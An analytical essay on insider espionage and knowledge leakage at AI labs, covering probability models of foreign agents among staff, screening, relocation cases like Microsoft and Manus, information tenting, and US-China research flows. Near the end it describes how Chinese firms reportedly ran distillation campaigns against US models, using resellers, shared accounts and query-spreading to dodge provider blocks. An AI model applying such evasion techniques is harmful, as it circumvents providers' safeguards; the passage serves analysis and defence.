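Without a measured rate, it is still possible to work out what different rates would mean. Suppose a lab has N employees and each has the same small chance, p, of being an agent. The chance that one particular employee is not an agent is 1 − p. If the employees are independent of each other, the chance that none of them is an agent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one agent is what remains:

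1 − (1 − p)^N

In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are Chinese nationals. If one in 1,000 of the Chinese nationals and one in 4,000 of the other staff are agents of a foreign state, each group contains one agent on average.

The chance that none of the 1,000 Chinese nationals is an agent is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For the other 4,000 it is 0.99975^4,000, also about 37%. Multiplying the two gives a 14% chance that the lab has no agent, and so an 86% chance that it has at least one.

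If the lab excluded every Chinese national, the chance of at least one agent would fall to 63%, because the other 4,000 staff would remain. If it then filled the 1,000 vacancies with people who are not Chinese nationals, the chance would be 71%. The lab would have lost 1,000 people, about 999 of whom were not agents.

The exclusion does cut the average number of agents from two to one, and two agents could do more damage than one, particularly if they had access to different things. Someone who thinks a single theft could be catastrophic might accept its drawbacks for that reduction. But the exclusion would not make the lab secure, and the remaining staff would need the same controls as before.

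The result depends heavily on the rates, as the table shows for the same lab.

| Agents among the 1,000 Chinese nationals | Agents among the other 4,000 staff | Chance of at least one agent | Chance after excluding all Chinese nationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 86% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 71% | 63% |
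| 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 | over 99% | 10% |

A ban would help most in the last row. If agents were common among Chinese nationals and almost absent elsewhere, it would remove most of the risk. In the third row, a ban would cut the average number of agents from 20 to ten, but the lab would still almost certainly have at least one. Nobody knows which row, if any, is close to the truth, and the known cases are not enough to tell.

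By the same formula, Coxon's 90% chance of at least one agent implies an average rate of about 1 in 2,200 at a lab of 5,000 people, or two or three agents in the whole company. Even if all of them were among 1,000 Chinese nationals, more than 99.7% of that group would not be agents. Coxon could therefore be right about the spies and still have many Chinese friends at work who had nothing to do with them. Anyone who assumed a similar rate would reach a similar figure without having worked at a lab, so his 90% does not show that he knew something others did not.

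The assumption of independence is doubtful because an agent may recommend friends for jobs or recruit colleagues, and an intelligence service that has succeeded once may try the same company again. Agents would then be concentrated in a few labs. For the same average rate, a given lab would be more likely to have no agents and also more likely to have several.

### What a screening test would find

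Many people who reject a ban propose closer screening instead. Suppose the lab in the example tests its 1,000 Chinese nationals with a screen that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The screen would flag about 50 innocent people and, on average, 0.9 agents, so a flagged person would have about a 1 in 56 chance of being an agent.

That is much higher than the 1 in 1,000 the lab started with, so a flag would be a reason to look more closely, perhaps by checking which files the person had opened. It would be a very poor reason to dismiss anyone. If the lab dismissed all 51, at least 50 of them would usually be innocent, and there would still be a 67% chance that the lab employed an agent, mostly because of the 4,000 people it had not tested.

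Testing all 5,000 staff with the same screen would work better than banning Chinese nationals. It would wrongly flag about 250 people and catch, on average, 1.8 of the two agents. If the lab removed or closely restricted everyone flagged, the chance that an agent remained would be 18%, compared with 63% under the ban, and the lab would affect a quarter as many innocent people. The result holds for any lab where a good share of the agents are not Chinese nationals.

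The screen, like the rates, is hypothetical, and real ones are probably less accurate. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through a similar example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. It assumed a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supported, set to catch eight of the ten. The test would also flag 1,598 people who were not spies. At that error rate, a lab that tested 1,000 Chinese nationals would flag about 160 innocent people. If each of the 1,000 had a one-in-1,000 chance of being an agent, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was.

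## What moving operations changes and what it leaves

Some proposals would move the work instead of screening the staff. A US company can close its research office in China, and a US lab could put its most sensitive research on a guarded site. Companies with Chinese founders have also moved abroad, as the start-up Manus did when it left China for Singapore. Moving does not remove the risk, because people keep what they know wherever they work. But it does affect how easily someone can copy files, how closely an employer can supervise staff, and which government can force them to cooperate. It can also make people resign and take their knowledge to another employer.

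| Route | Closing a US company's office in China | Moving a US lab to a guarded site | Moving a Chinese-founded company to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files | Files leave Chinese territory, but staff elsewhere can still copy them | Much harder, if the site controls every connection out | Little change unless the company also cuts off its Chinese affiliates |
| Remembered secrets | No change | No change for each person, though fewer people may know them | No change |
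| Talk with friends and family | Less contact in person; calls and visits continue | Much less while staff live on the site | Less contact in person; calls and visits continue |
| Pressure on relatives | Still possible if relatives stay in China | Still possible, but supervisors may notice sooner | Still possible if relatives stay in China |
| Orders from the Chinese state | Harder to enforce on staff who leave | Little change, since the lab was already in the US | Harder to enforce, except on affiliates and visitors |
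| Later job change | More likely at first, because some staff refuse to move | More likely at first; the site may delay departures after that | Little change |

### Large files and short ideas

A secured building protects model weights far better than algorithmic secrets. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race between the US and China, compares stealing two terabytes of weights with stealing one kilobyte of secrets, about a paragraph of text. Dean describes the secrets as a million times smaller, but his figures make them two billion times smaller.

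Because the weights are so large, a lab can protect them by limiting how much data can leave its data centre. To steal all two terabytes within two months, a thief would have to send about three megabits every second without a break. If the lab keeps all outgoing traffic below that rate, the theft takes longer and its security staff have more time to notice it. At three megabits per second, the paragraph of text would leave in about three thousandths of a second, and an employee could also remember it.

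The limit is hard to apply to machines that serve customers, because they send data out all day. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of how to protect weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from an AI system connected to the internet. The limit is easier to apply to unreleased models.

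To protect weights, a lab mainly has to secure its computers, and most of its researchers could stay where they are. Ideas are different because researchers remember them. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company have broad access to its algorithmic secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

The best evidence on what happens when a company asks its researchers to move comes from Microsoft, which in 2024 offered staff in China jobs abroad. The first reports said 700 to 800 people received offers, mostly Chinese engineers working on cloud computing, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions*. The destinations included the US, Ireland and Australia. Feng and Pan's *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions* cites a source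 who said the company had also stopped hiring in China.

A later Reuters investigation, published in Business Standard as *Microsoft retreats in China*, gives a higher number of offers. Two people familiar with the matter said Microsoft had offered transfers to 1,000 top engineers and that only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead went to Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do high-level research and stay near their families. Microsoft confirmed that it had offered transfers but gave no details.

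The offer may therefore have sent some of Microsoft's expertise to Chinese employers sooner, but probably few secrets. US export controls had already kept the company's engineers in China away from its most advanced technology, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US lawmakers in 2023 that the company did no research there on quantum computing or other sensitive subjects. Those limits would have protected the technology whether or not the engineers accepted the offer.

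Moving the third who accepted reduced one risk but may have increased another. Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to help the state's intelligence work, and the police can enforce that more easily on someone in Beijing than on someone in Seattle. But many of those who moved presumably still have relatives in China. They may also have gained access to more sensitive work, so if Chinese intelligence recruited one of them, the harm to Microsoft could now be greater.

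Microsoft considered closing its research lab in China but decided to relocate some of its best people instead, and it has since opened labs in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo. Its other operations in China have kept shrinking, and corporate filings show that at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures have closed in the past five years. In June 2026 it was cutting 200 to 400 jobs in its Azure cloud business in Beijing and Shanghai, its third reduction in China in two years, according to *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) discusses the cuts in the context of tighter rules in both countries on moving data across borders.

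These closures are poor evidence that Microsoft feared leaks. China provided only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, and Chinese government buyers had turned to domestic software. The company stayed partly for access to Chinese engineers.

Closing the lab would also have done nothing about the people it had already trained. Former staff include senior leaders at DeepSeek and at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. They learned the work at an American company without leaving China, so they would not appear in a count of people who cross borders. The Stanford count of scientists returning to China, which draws on the output of 1.2 million scholars according to Times Higher Education, records where people work but not what they bring with them.

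### Manus and its move to Singapore

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant direction. It started in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore, around the time Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investment firm, led a funding round. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the company for $2 billion.

The Chinese government still had ways to stop the sale. In March 2026 its economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, who live in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The authorities had brought no charges. Some of the company's affiliates were also still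 registered in China.

In April a Chinese agency ordered Meta and Singapore-based Manus to cancel Meta's US$2 billion purchase of the AI firm. *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026) reports that Beijing feared promising AI firms would leave and their technology and talent would drain to the United States. Manus returned to independent operation in August (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

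In this case Beijing was trying to keep technology in China, and there is no public evidence that it asked the founders for Meta's secrets. But it could use the same power over people and affiliates to seek information. Moving the headquarters to Singapore weakened that power but did not end it.

Even though Manus was based in Singapore, Meta barred the company and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). This stopped further access but could not erase anything Manus staff had already learned about Meta's work.

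A Chinese company can also open an office in the United States and hire there. A researcher with a house and children at school in California could then join it without leaving the country, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse. But a US lab that suspected theft could pursue the office in American courts.

### A guarded site for a US lab

The model for a secured research site is Los Alamos, the town the US government built in New Mexico in 1943 to design the atomic bomb. Staff lived there with their families, could not discuss their work at home, and had to report contact with people outside their usual circles. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked there, still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union through a courier in nearby Santa Fe.

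In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for data centres with no outside connection and the security of a military base. Researchers would work only in rooms built for classified material, undergo strict vetting and constant monitoring, and have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He thought only the government could do this, because a company cannot threaten leakers with prison.

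In RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic secrets, comparable measures appear only at the fifth and highest level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed that level to withstand operations by about 1,000 specialists with a budget of up to $1 billion. It includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, which is awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. A lab would need years to build the facilities and have staff cleared.

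#### What isolation could achieve

A guarded site can delay the spread of secrets, though its researchers will still remember them. Some algorithmic secrets soon lose their value, so limiting researchers' outside contact for half a year may protect those secrets for as long as they matter. Isolation also cuts out casual conversation with outsiders, and an unexplained meeting or new relationship is easier to notice in a small closed community than in San Francisco.

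Aschenbrenner responds to the worry that controls would cause delay by arguing that the US would be better off working at 90% of its present speed and keeping its advances than working at full speed and losing all of them. He adds that no lab will accept the delay alone, because its competitors would overtake it, so all the labs have to accept it together. He also expects the government to impose such controls eventually, and thinks labs would lose less time by adopting them gradually than by adopting them in a crisis.

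His comparison assumes that everything leaks now and that nothing would leak after the move. Whether moving is worthwhile depends on how much leaks before and after. Suppose a lab's useful advantage is its speed multiplied by the share of its advances that it keeps, and that a guarded site slows it by 10%. If the site reduces leakage from 30% to 10%, the advantage rises from 70% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and the site is worth the delay. If the site reduces leakage from 10% to 5%, the advantage falls from 90% to about 86%, and the lab would do better to stay where it is.

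Nobody has measured how much technology leaks from the labs. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 without a public case of such a leak, though a successful theft might well have stayed secret.

#### Who would refuse to go

The delay could also be much longer than 10%, because some researchers would not move. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Nevo replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, since most work at the labs does not require direct access to the full weights of the best models. This answers Ball's objection for weights but is less convincing for ideas, which many more people need for their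 daily work. According to a later RAND study that Nevo co-wrote, the conflict between security and productivity is likely to be sharper for ideas.

The Microsoft offer gives a rough idea of how many might refuse. If a lab told the 200 people who know its latest methods to move to a guarded site and a third agreed, about 133 would stay behind. They could then look for new jobs while still knowing the lab's newest secrets. The comparison is imperfect, since Microsoft's engineers had to leave their country and could easily find good work at home. Many researchers at a US lab would stay in their own country, but they would have to accept much stricter living conditions. A lab could keep some of those who refused on less sensitive work until their knowledge was out of date, but it would still lose their help on its most important projects.

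#### The AI 2027 scenario

In AI 2027, relocation comes late and only partly solves the problem of leaks. Dean first assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to recent secrets are leaking them, either as spies or under coercion. He bases this on the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, or about five people. He then raises the rate to 1% in 2026 as Chinese efforts increase.

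During 2027 the leading US company cuts the number of people with access from about 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100. Moving the remaining researchers and disconnecting their networks protects the secrets from the most capable states only in 2028, mostly because superhuman AI systems do the surveillance.

If each person has a 1% chance of being an agent, the chance of at least one agent is 87% among 200 people and 63% among 100, which is why cutting the number of people comes first. A guarded site alone would not change either figure and could only make it harder for an agent to pass anything on. The 1% rate is an assumption, and the Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to how many people would leak to China today, because its spies mostly acted out of political sympathy for the Soviet Union.

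A new site could also bring new risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on a possible government-run effort, warns that a site built from existing parts could contain hidden Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices. It adds that making those parts in the United States would take years, and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

### Secrecy without moving

Labs can reduce the number of people who know a secret without moving anyone. OpenAI did this in 2024 and 2025, the Financial Times reported. Under a system that staff call "information tenting", only people with clearance for a project may work on it or discuss it. While the company was developing o1, cleared employees had to check that a colleague was also cleared before discussing it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

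OpenAI has put fingerprint scanners on some doors and keeps internal systems off the internet unless someone approves a connection, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. It also vets staff more closely and has hired more security people, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

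Restricting access in this way can matter more than changing the location. Aschenbrenner thinks probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know the main details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. At Dean's starting rate of 0.5%, a group of 1,000 people would almost certainly include at least one agent, while a group of 40 would have an 18% chance of including one. An intelligence service would try harder to recruit those 40, so the true chance could be higher, but the lab could watch 40 people much more closely than 1,000.

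Aschenbrenner's own example of successful secrecy also weakens the case for a remote site. People at quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet these firms keep their secrets while working from ordinary offices in large cities, though they may not face the full effort of a foreign state.

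City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that tenting frustrated some OpenAI teams and slowed collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even with tenting, an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show one team another team's secrets. This problem is growing now that AI writes most of the leading labs' code.

Tenting also does not prevent copying by distillation, because it only limits what staff can see. OpenAI sped up its changes after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025 that OpenAI said was built by distillation, and it added separate protections against that method. Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may also have been reacting to Meta, which was hiring OpenAI's researchers at the time.

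The recorder hidden at OpenAI exposed another gap. Fingerprint scanners and project lists control who joins a conversation, but someone who enters the room beforehand can leave a device there. Searching rooms for hidden devices would help, and it costs much less than moving a lab. RAND's framework includes monitoring for unauthorised radio signals and connected devices only from its fourth level. This monitoring would miss a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it, so someone would still have to search rooms by hand.

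### Whether the labs' security plans cover insiders

RAND's levels run from one to five, and a company must reach the third before it can expect to stop an ordinary insider, such as a disgruntled researcher. The third level requires a formal programme against insider threats, including software that flags unusual behaviour, screening of new staff and strict procedures when people leave. The fourth is meant to stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. It adds rules on foreign travel, a duty to report certain relationships, and compulsory holidays, because wrongdoing may come to light when someone else does the employee's job.

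Outside estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the leading labs below the third level. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at the second level in protecting their weights, mainly because of insider risk, and that Google might be at the third. According to Situational Awareness, Google DeepMind had rated itself zero on its own scale of zero to four. These estimates are old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired many more counterintelligence staff.

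The labs' security commitments are also voluntary. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found them inconsistent and questioned whether competing companies would do enough by themselves. It suggests, among other things, giving the labs more access to the government's vetting programmes and to its security testers, who try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. A lab could use both without moving any staff.

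## What each country learns from the other

Information flows both ways between the United States and China, and the balance depends on the kind of information. Chinese scientists draw more on American research than American scientists do on Chinese research, and Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones. The United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers who come, and its companies can download strong Chinese models and read how their developers built them. Washington worries most about private know-how reaching China, but nobody has measured how much of it moves in either direction.

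| What moves | Main direction | Public evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | To the US | Student numbers and career records | What people tell former classmates and colleagues |
| Published research | Both ways, but more from the US to China | Citations and joint papers, mostly up to 2021–2023 | Most of the period since US labs became more secretive |
| Model weights | From China to the US | Downloads, and products built on Chinese models | What US labs learn from studying them |
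| Model outputs | From the US to China | Complaints by US companies and agencies | How much the outputs improved Chinese models |
| Private know-how | Unknown | A few court cases and job changes | Anything passed on in conversation |
| How far the other side has got | Both ways | Tests of released models | Models that neither side has released |

### Students, language and personal contacts

The United States had 254,458 students from China in the 2025/26 academic year, 4% fewer than the year before, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). About 114,000 of them were graduate students, the group AI labs recruit from. China had only 1,749 American students in 2023/24, The PIE News reports. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) ranks China second among sources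 of international students in the United States and 30th among the places where Americans study abroad.

The Chinese total includes graduates who have stayed to work on a student visa, while the American one covers students earning academic credit abroad. This difference in definition could not account for a ratio of 145 to one. Both counts include every subject, so neither shows how many people study AI.

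Some Americans avoid going to China because they fear it would disqualify them from holding a security clearance. Rosie Levine, who directs the US-China Education Trust, told The PIE News that there was no clear evidence of this, and that the government cannot hire enough people with firsthand experience of China.

Language adds to the imbalance. *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (The China Project, 2019) quotes Jeff Ding, an Oxford researcher who translated Chinese writing about AI. He said that most Chinese researchers could read English and that nearly all major Western developments were immediately translated into Chinese, but that the reverse was not true. AI translation has since removed much of the barrier, but an American still has to know which Chinese paper or online discussion is worth translating.

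Many researchers in China also have former classmates, supervisors or colleagues at US labs, whom they can ask what people there are working on. These contacts are lawful and ordinary, and nobody has counted how often private technical details come up. US labs can learn from them too. A researcher in San Francisco who reads Chinese and knows people at Tsinghua can tell an American team which new results to take seriously.

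Researchers' ties to their home country may weaken with time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, followed 8,179 scientists who had moved abroad once. Their joint work with colleagues in their home country fell sharply after the move and then levelled off, while work with colleagues in the new country kept growing. Few of these scientists may have been Chinese, because the five largest groups came from the US, Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy. Co-authorship also doesn't measure private conversation, which can continue long after two people stop writing papers together.

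The United States gains the researchers themselves, since the Carnegie Endowment follow-up found that most of them stay. American employers get most of their working lives, although China paid for much of their early education.

### China's limits on travel

The Chinese government is now trying to stop its own AI specialists from taking knowledge abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that government agencies had begun to require some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling overseas (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). They included start-up founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not necessarily for their rank or employer, and it was unclear how many they had chosen.

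China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, which are known to keep their senior executives' passports. Private AI companies had more freedom. Some of their engineers had to report foreign trips but did not always need permission. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not forbid them to go.

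China has tightened its exit rules since May. New exit and entry regulations took effect on 15 September and expressly allow the authorities to stop people from leaving if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Its sources expected the list to grow, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report.

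The restrictions are good evidence that Beijing thinks its AI staff know things worth protecting, though it could be wrong, but they are poor evidence of how much has leaked. They also reduce what China learns, because engineers who cannot attend a conference in San Diego miss what they could have learned there. Bloomberg adds that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before anyone considers them important. If many leave early, the United States will gain some of the people the policy was meant to keep in China.

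### Citations and joint papers

Scientists and inventors usually cite the published work they build on, so citations give a rough measure of who learns from whom. Wu and colleagues found that in all fields of science between 2000 and 2022, Chinese papers had a far stronger tendency to cite American work than American papers had to cite Chinese work. Their model allows for distance and for how much each city publishes. American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research.

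The pattern in AI patents is similar. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used a language model to pick out AI patents granted in the US up to 2023 and in China from 2010 to 2023. They then calculated how readily Chinese patents cite American ones, compared with Chinese ones:

(citations to US patents ÷ US patents available to cite) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available to cite)

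A result of 1 means that a Chinese inventor is as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one. If Chinese patents cite a pool of 1,000 American patents 200 times and a pool of 2,000 Chinese patents 800 times, the rates are 0.2 and 0.4 citations per patent, and the result is 0.5. The calculation divides by the size of each pool because China's has grown so fast that a simple count would make its inventors look more inward-looking than they are. Fang and colleagues made the same calculation for American patents that cite Chinese ones.

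Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than non-AI Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than non-AI American patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-heavy fields, and smaller in hardware. Citations in both directions have intensified since about 2005, so Fang and colleagues find little sign that the two countries' AI research is separating.

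However, they sort patents by the office that granted them. Samsung, Canon and Sony are among the largest holders of US AI patents, so some of China's apparent reliance on American inventions is reliance on Korean and Japanese companies. Patents also cover only inventions that someone has chosen to publish, so they leave out algorithmic secrets.

Americans may cite Chinese work less because it is less useful to them, or because they overlook it. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) studied the second possibility in chemistry by comparing articles of similar observable quality. A 2022 draft of the study found that American researchers cited Chinese articles 28% less often than comparable ones from elsewhere. If AI researchers behave the same way, the citation figures partly reflect Americans' failure to learn from Chinese work that was open to them. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive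 Impact* (2026) raises the related possibility that China's habit of citing itself partly results from the huge number of Chinese papers now available to cite.

Joint papers are harder to treat as a one-way flow of knowledge, because co-authors learn from each other. Researchers in the two countries co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). But the US and China publish so much that they would rank first even if their researchers tended to avoid each other. To account for this, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, generated random networks in which each country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. The number of US-China papers grew between 2000 and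 2021, but it fell further and further below what the random networks predicted. Citations between the two countries showed the same pattern.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers 496,577 papers up to 2021, finds that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors had slipped since 2017. China's output was growing so quickly that the share of its papers written with Americans could fall even as their number rose.

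Collaboration has probably weakened since. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in international co-authorship in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less joint work between China and the US. The number of joint US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. Zhang's *China-US divide extends to AI, both in research and real life* describes a study in which two doctoral students found that the two countries' citation networks in machine learning separated between 2012 and 2021. The students had also heard that Chinese and Western academics did not eat or talk together at conferences.

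Most of these studies stop before 2024, when DeepSeek and other Chinese companies began to attract wide attention for their published models and methods. The studies support the view that China learned more from published American work up to that point, but they cannot show whether this is still true.

### Chinese models in American products

The best case that the US now learns a good deal from China comes from Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified in April to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He agreed that Chinese companies copy the outputs of American models and that the US should prevent it. But he also described a large flow of knowledge to the US through Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt, and the detailed technical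 reports that often come with them.

Chan said that total downloads of Chinese models have passed those of American models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers there have also based more new models on Chinese ones than on American ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast, capable and inexpensive. A growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups also build on Chinese models.

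Downloads measure use, and companies learn little about building a model by using one. They learn more from the technical reports. Chan's examples are mostly ways of getting more from fewer chips, which Chinese companies need because export controls and tighter budgets limit the chips they can buy. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model works out which parts of a text relate to each other, that needs less computing. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has adopted it. Moonshot published a related design that can handle a million tokens (pieces of words) at once and needs much less computing and memory. It also released a model that stores its numbers in four bits each, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run.

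These methods would have been valuable algorithmic secrets if their inventors had kept them private. An American lab can use them for free, and may gain more from them than the inventors did because it has more chips. Chan says American researchers recognise the work as genuine innovation. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from a team led by Alibaba's Qwen researchers.

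Little public evidence shows which Chinese methods the US frontier labs have adopted, because American companies, as Chan told the committee, have pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings. Chinese labs often disclose the American ideas they use in their technical reports, but US labs can adopt Chinese ideas without disclosing it. Public sources therefore probably understate how much the US labs learn from China.

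This openness may not last. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict sending the weights and source code of the most powerful models abroad. The restriction would apply to models trained on data that Beijing considers important if they have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is large enough to meet the size threshold.

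The draft excludes open-source technology that is already public and promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering transfers of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final, which no earlier draft had required. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing would not treat ordinary foreign use through a website or app as an export.

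Beijing therefore seems to want to control open releases more than to end them. It also has a commercial reason to let them continue, because openness has won Chinese companies users around the world. But officials who grant licences automatically this year could refuse them later, and American start-ups that depend on Chinese models would then have to look elsewhere for newer ones.

### What the distillation complaints allege

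In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek had stolen its intellectual property through large-scale distillation. On the same day Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The same article reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using the 24,000 fake accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

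*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September, gives the most detail. It describes how six Chinese companies obtained billions of tokens from American models. They bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Their software spread the questions over many accounts and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The companies wanted the answers, and the written reasoning behind them where they could get it, as training examples. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

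The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development work. Chan had told Congress five months earlier that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain the progress made by Chinese AI labs", because copying outputs can improve a model only so far. These views differ less than they seem to. A large training run uses trillions of words, so billions of tokens of copied output could supply only a small part of a model's initial training text. They could matter much more later, when developers refine the model with fewer, well-chosen examples. Most of the skills the agencies list, such as reasoning, coding and tool use, depend heavily on that stage. A company still needs a strong model to refine, and the methods and chips to train it.

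Some details in the warning don't fit together. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights that anyone can use. These slips are a reason for caution about the more detailed claims, but they don't refute the main accusation, which matches what three American companies reported separately.

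Distillation also gives the American side information. A Chinese lab has to send its questions to an American company's servers, and the questions reveal what it is trying to improve. The agencies could say that Moonshot was targeting mathematics and software engineering, and that MiniMax's engineers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for internal work. China has noticed a similar risk. Its internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' queries to Claude, InternetUA reports, citing Gizmodo.

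American companies can also make the outputs less useful. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night without a human user's pauses, then varying the answers those accounts receive or switching them to a weaker model without notice (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). In May, Uren doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese labs much (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). If he is right, Chinese labs will keep collecting outputs however well US labs vet their staff.

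### Why a narrowing gap does not show an insider leak

Each side can judge the other's progress by testing its released models. Chan estimated in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones, and Chinese companies narrowed the gap further that summer. Open weights make Chinese models especially easy to examine. Neither side can test the other's unreleased models, so an insider who described a US lab's next model would give a Chinese competitor information it could not get from benchmarks.

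According to Chan, Chinese labs catch up quickly because of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. None of the four he names requires an insider, although people sometimes take the labs' speed as a sign that American secrets are leaking through staff. Chinese researchers can also read what American scientists publish, and they make discoveries of their own.

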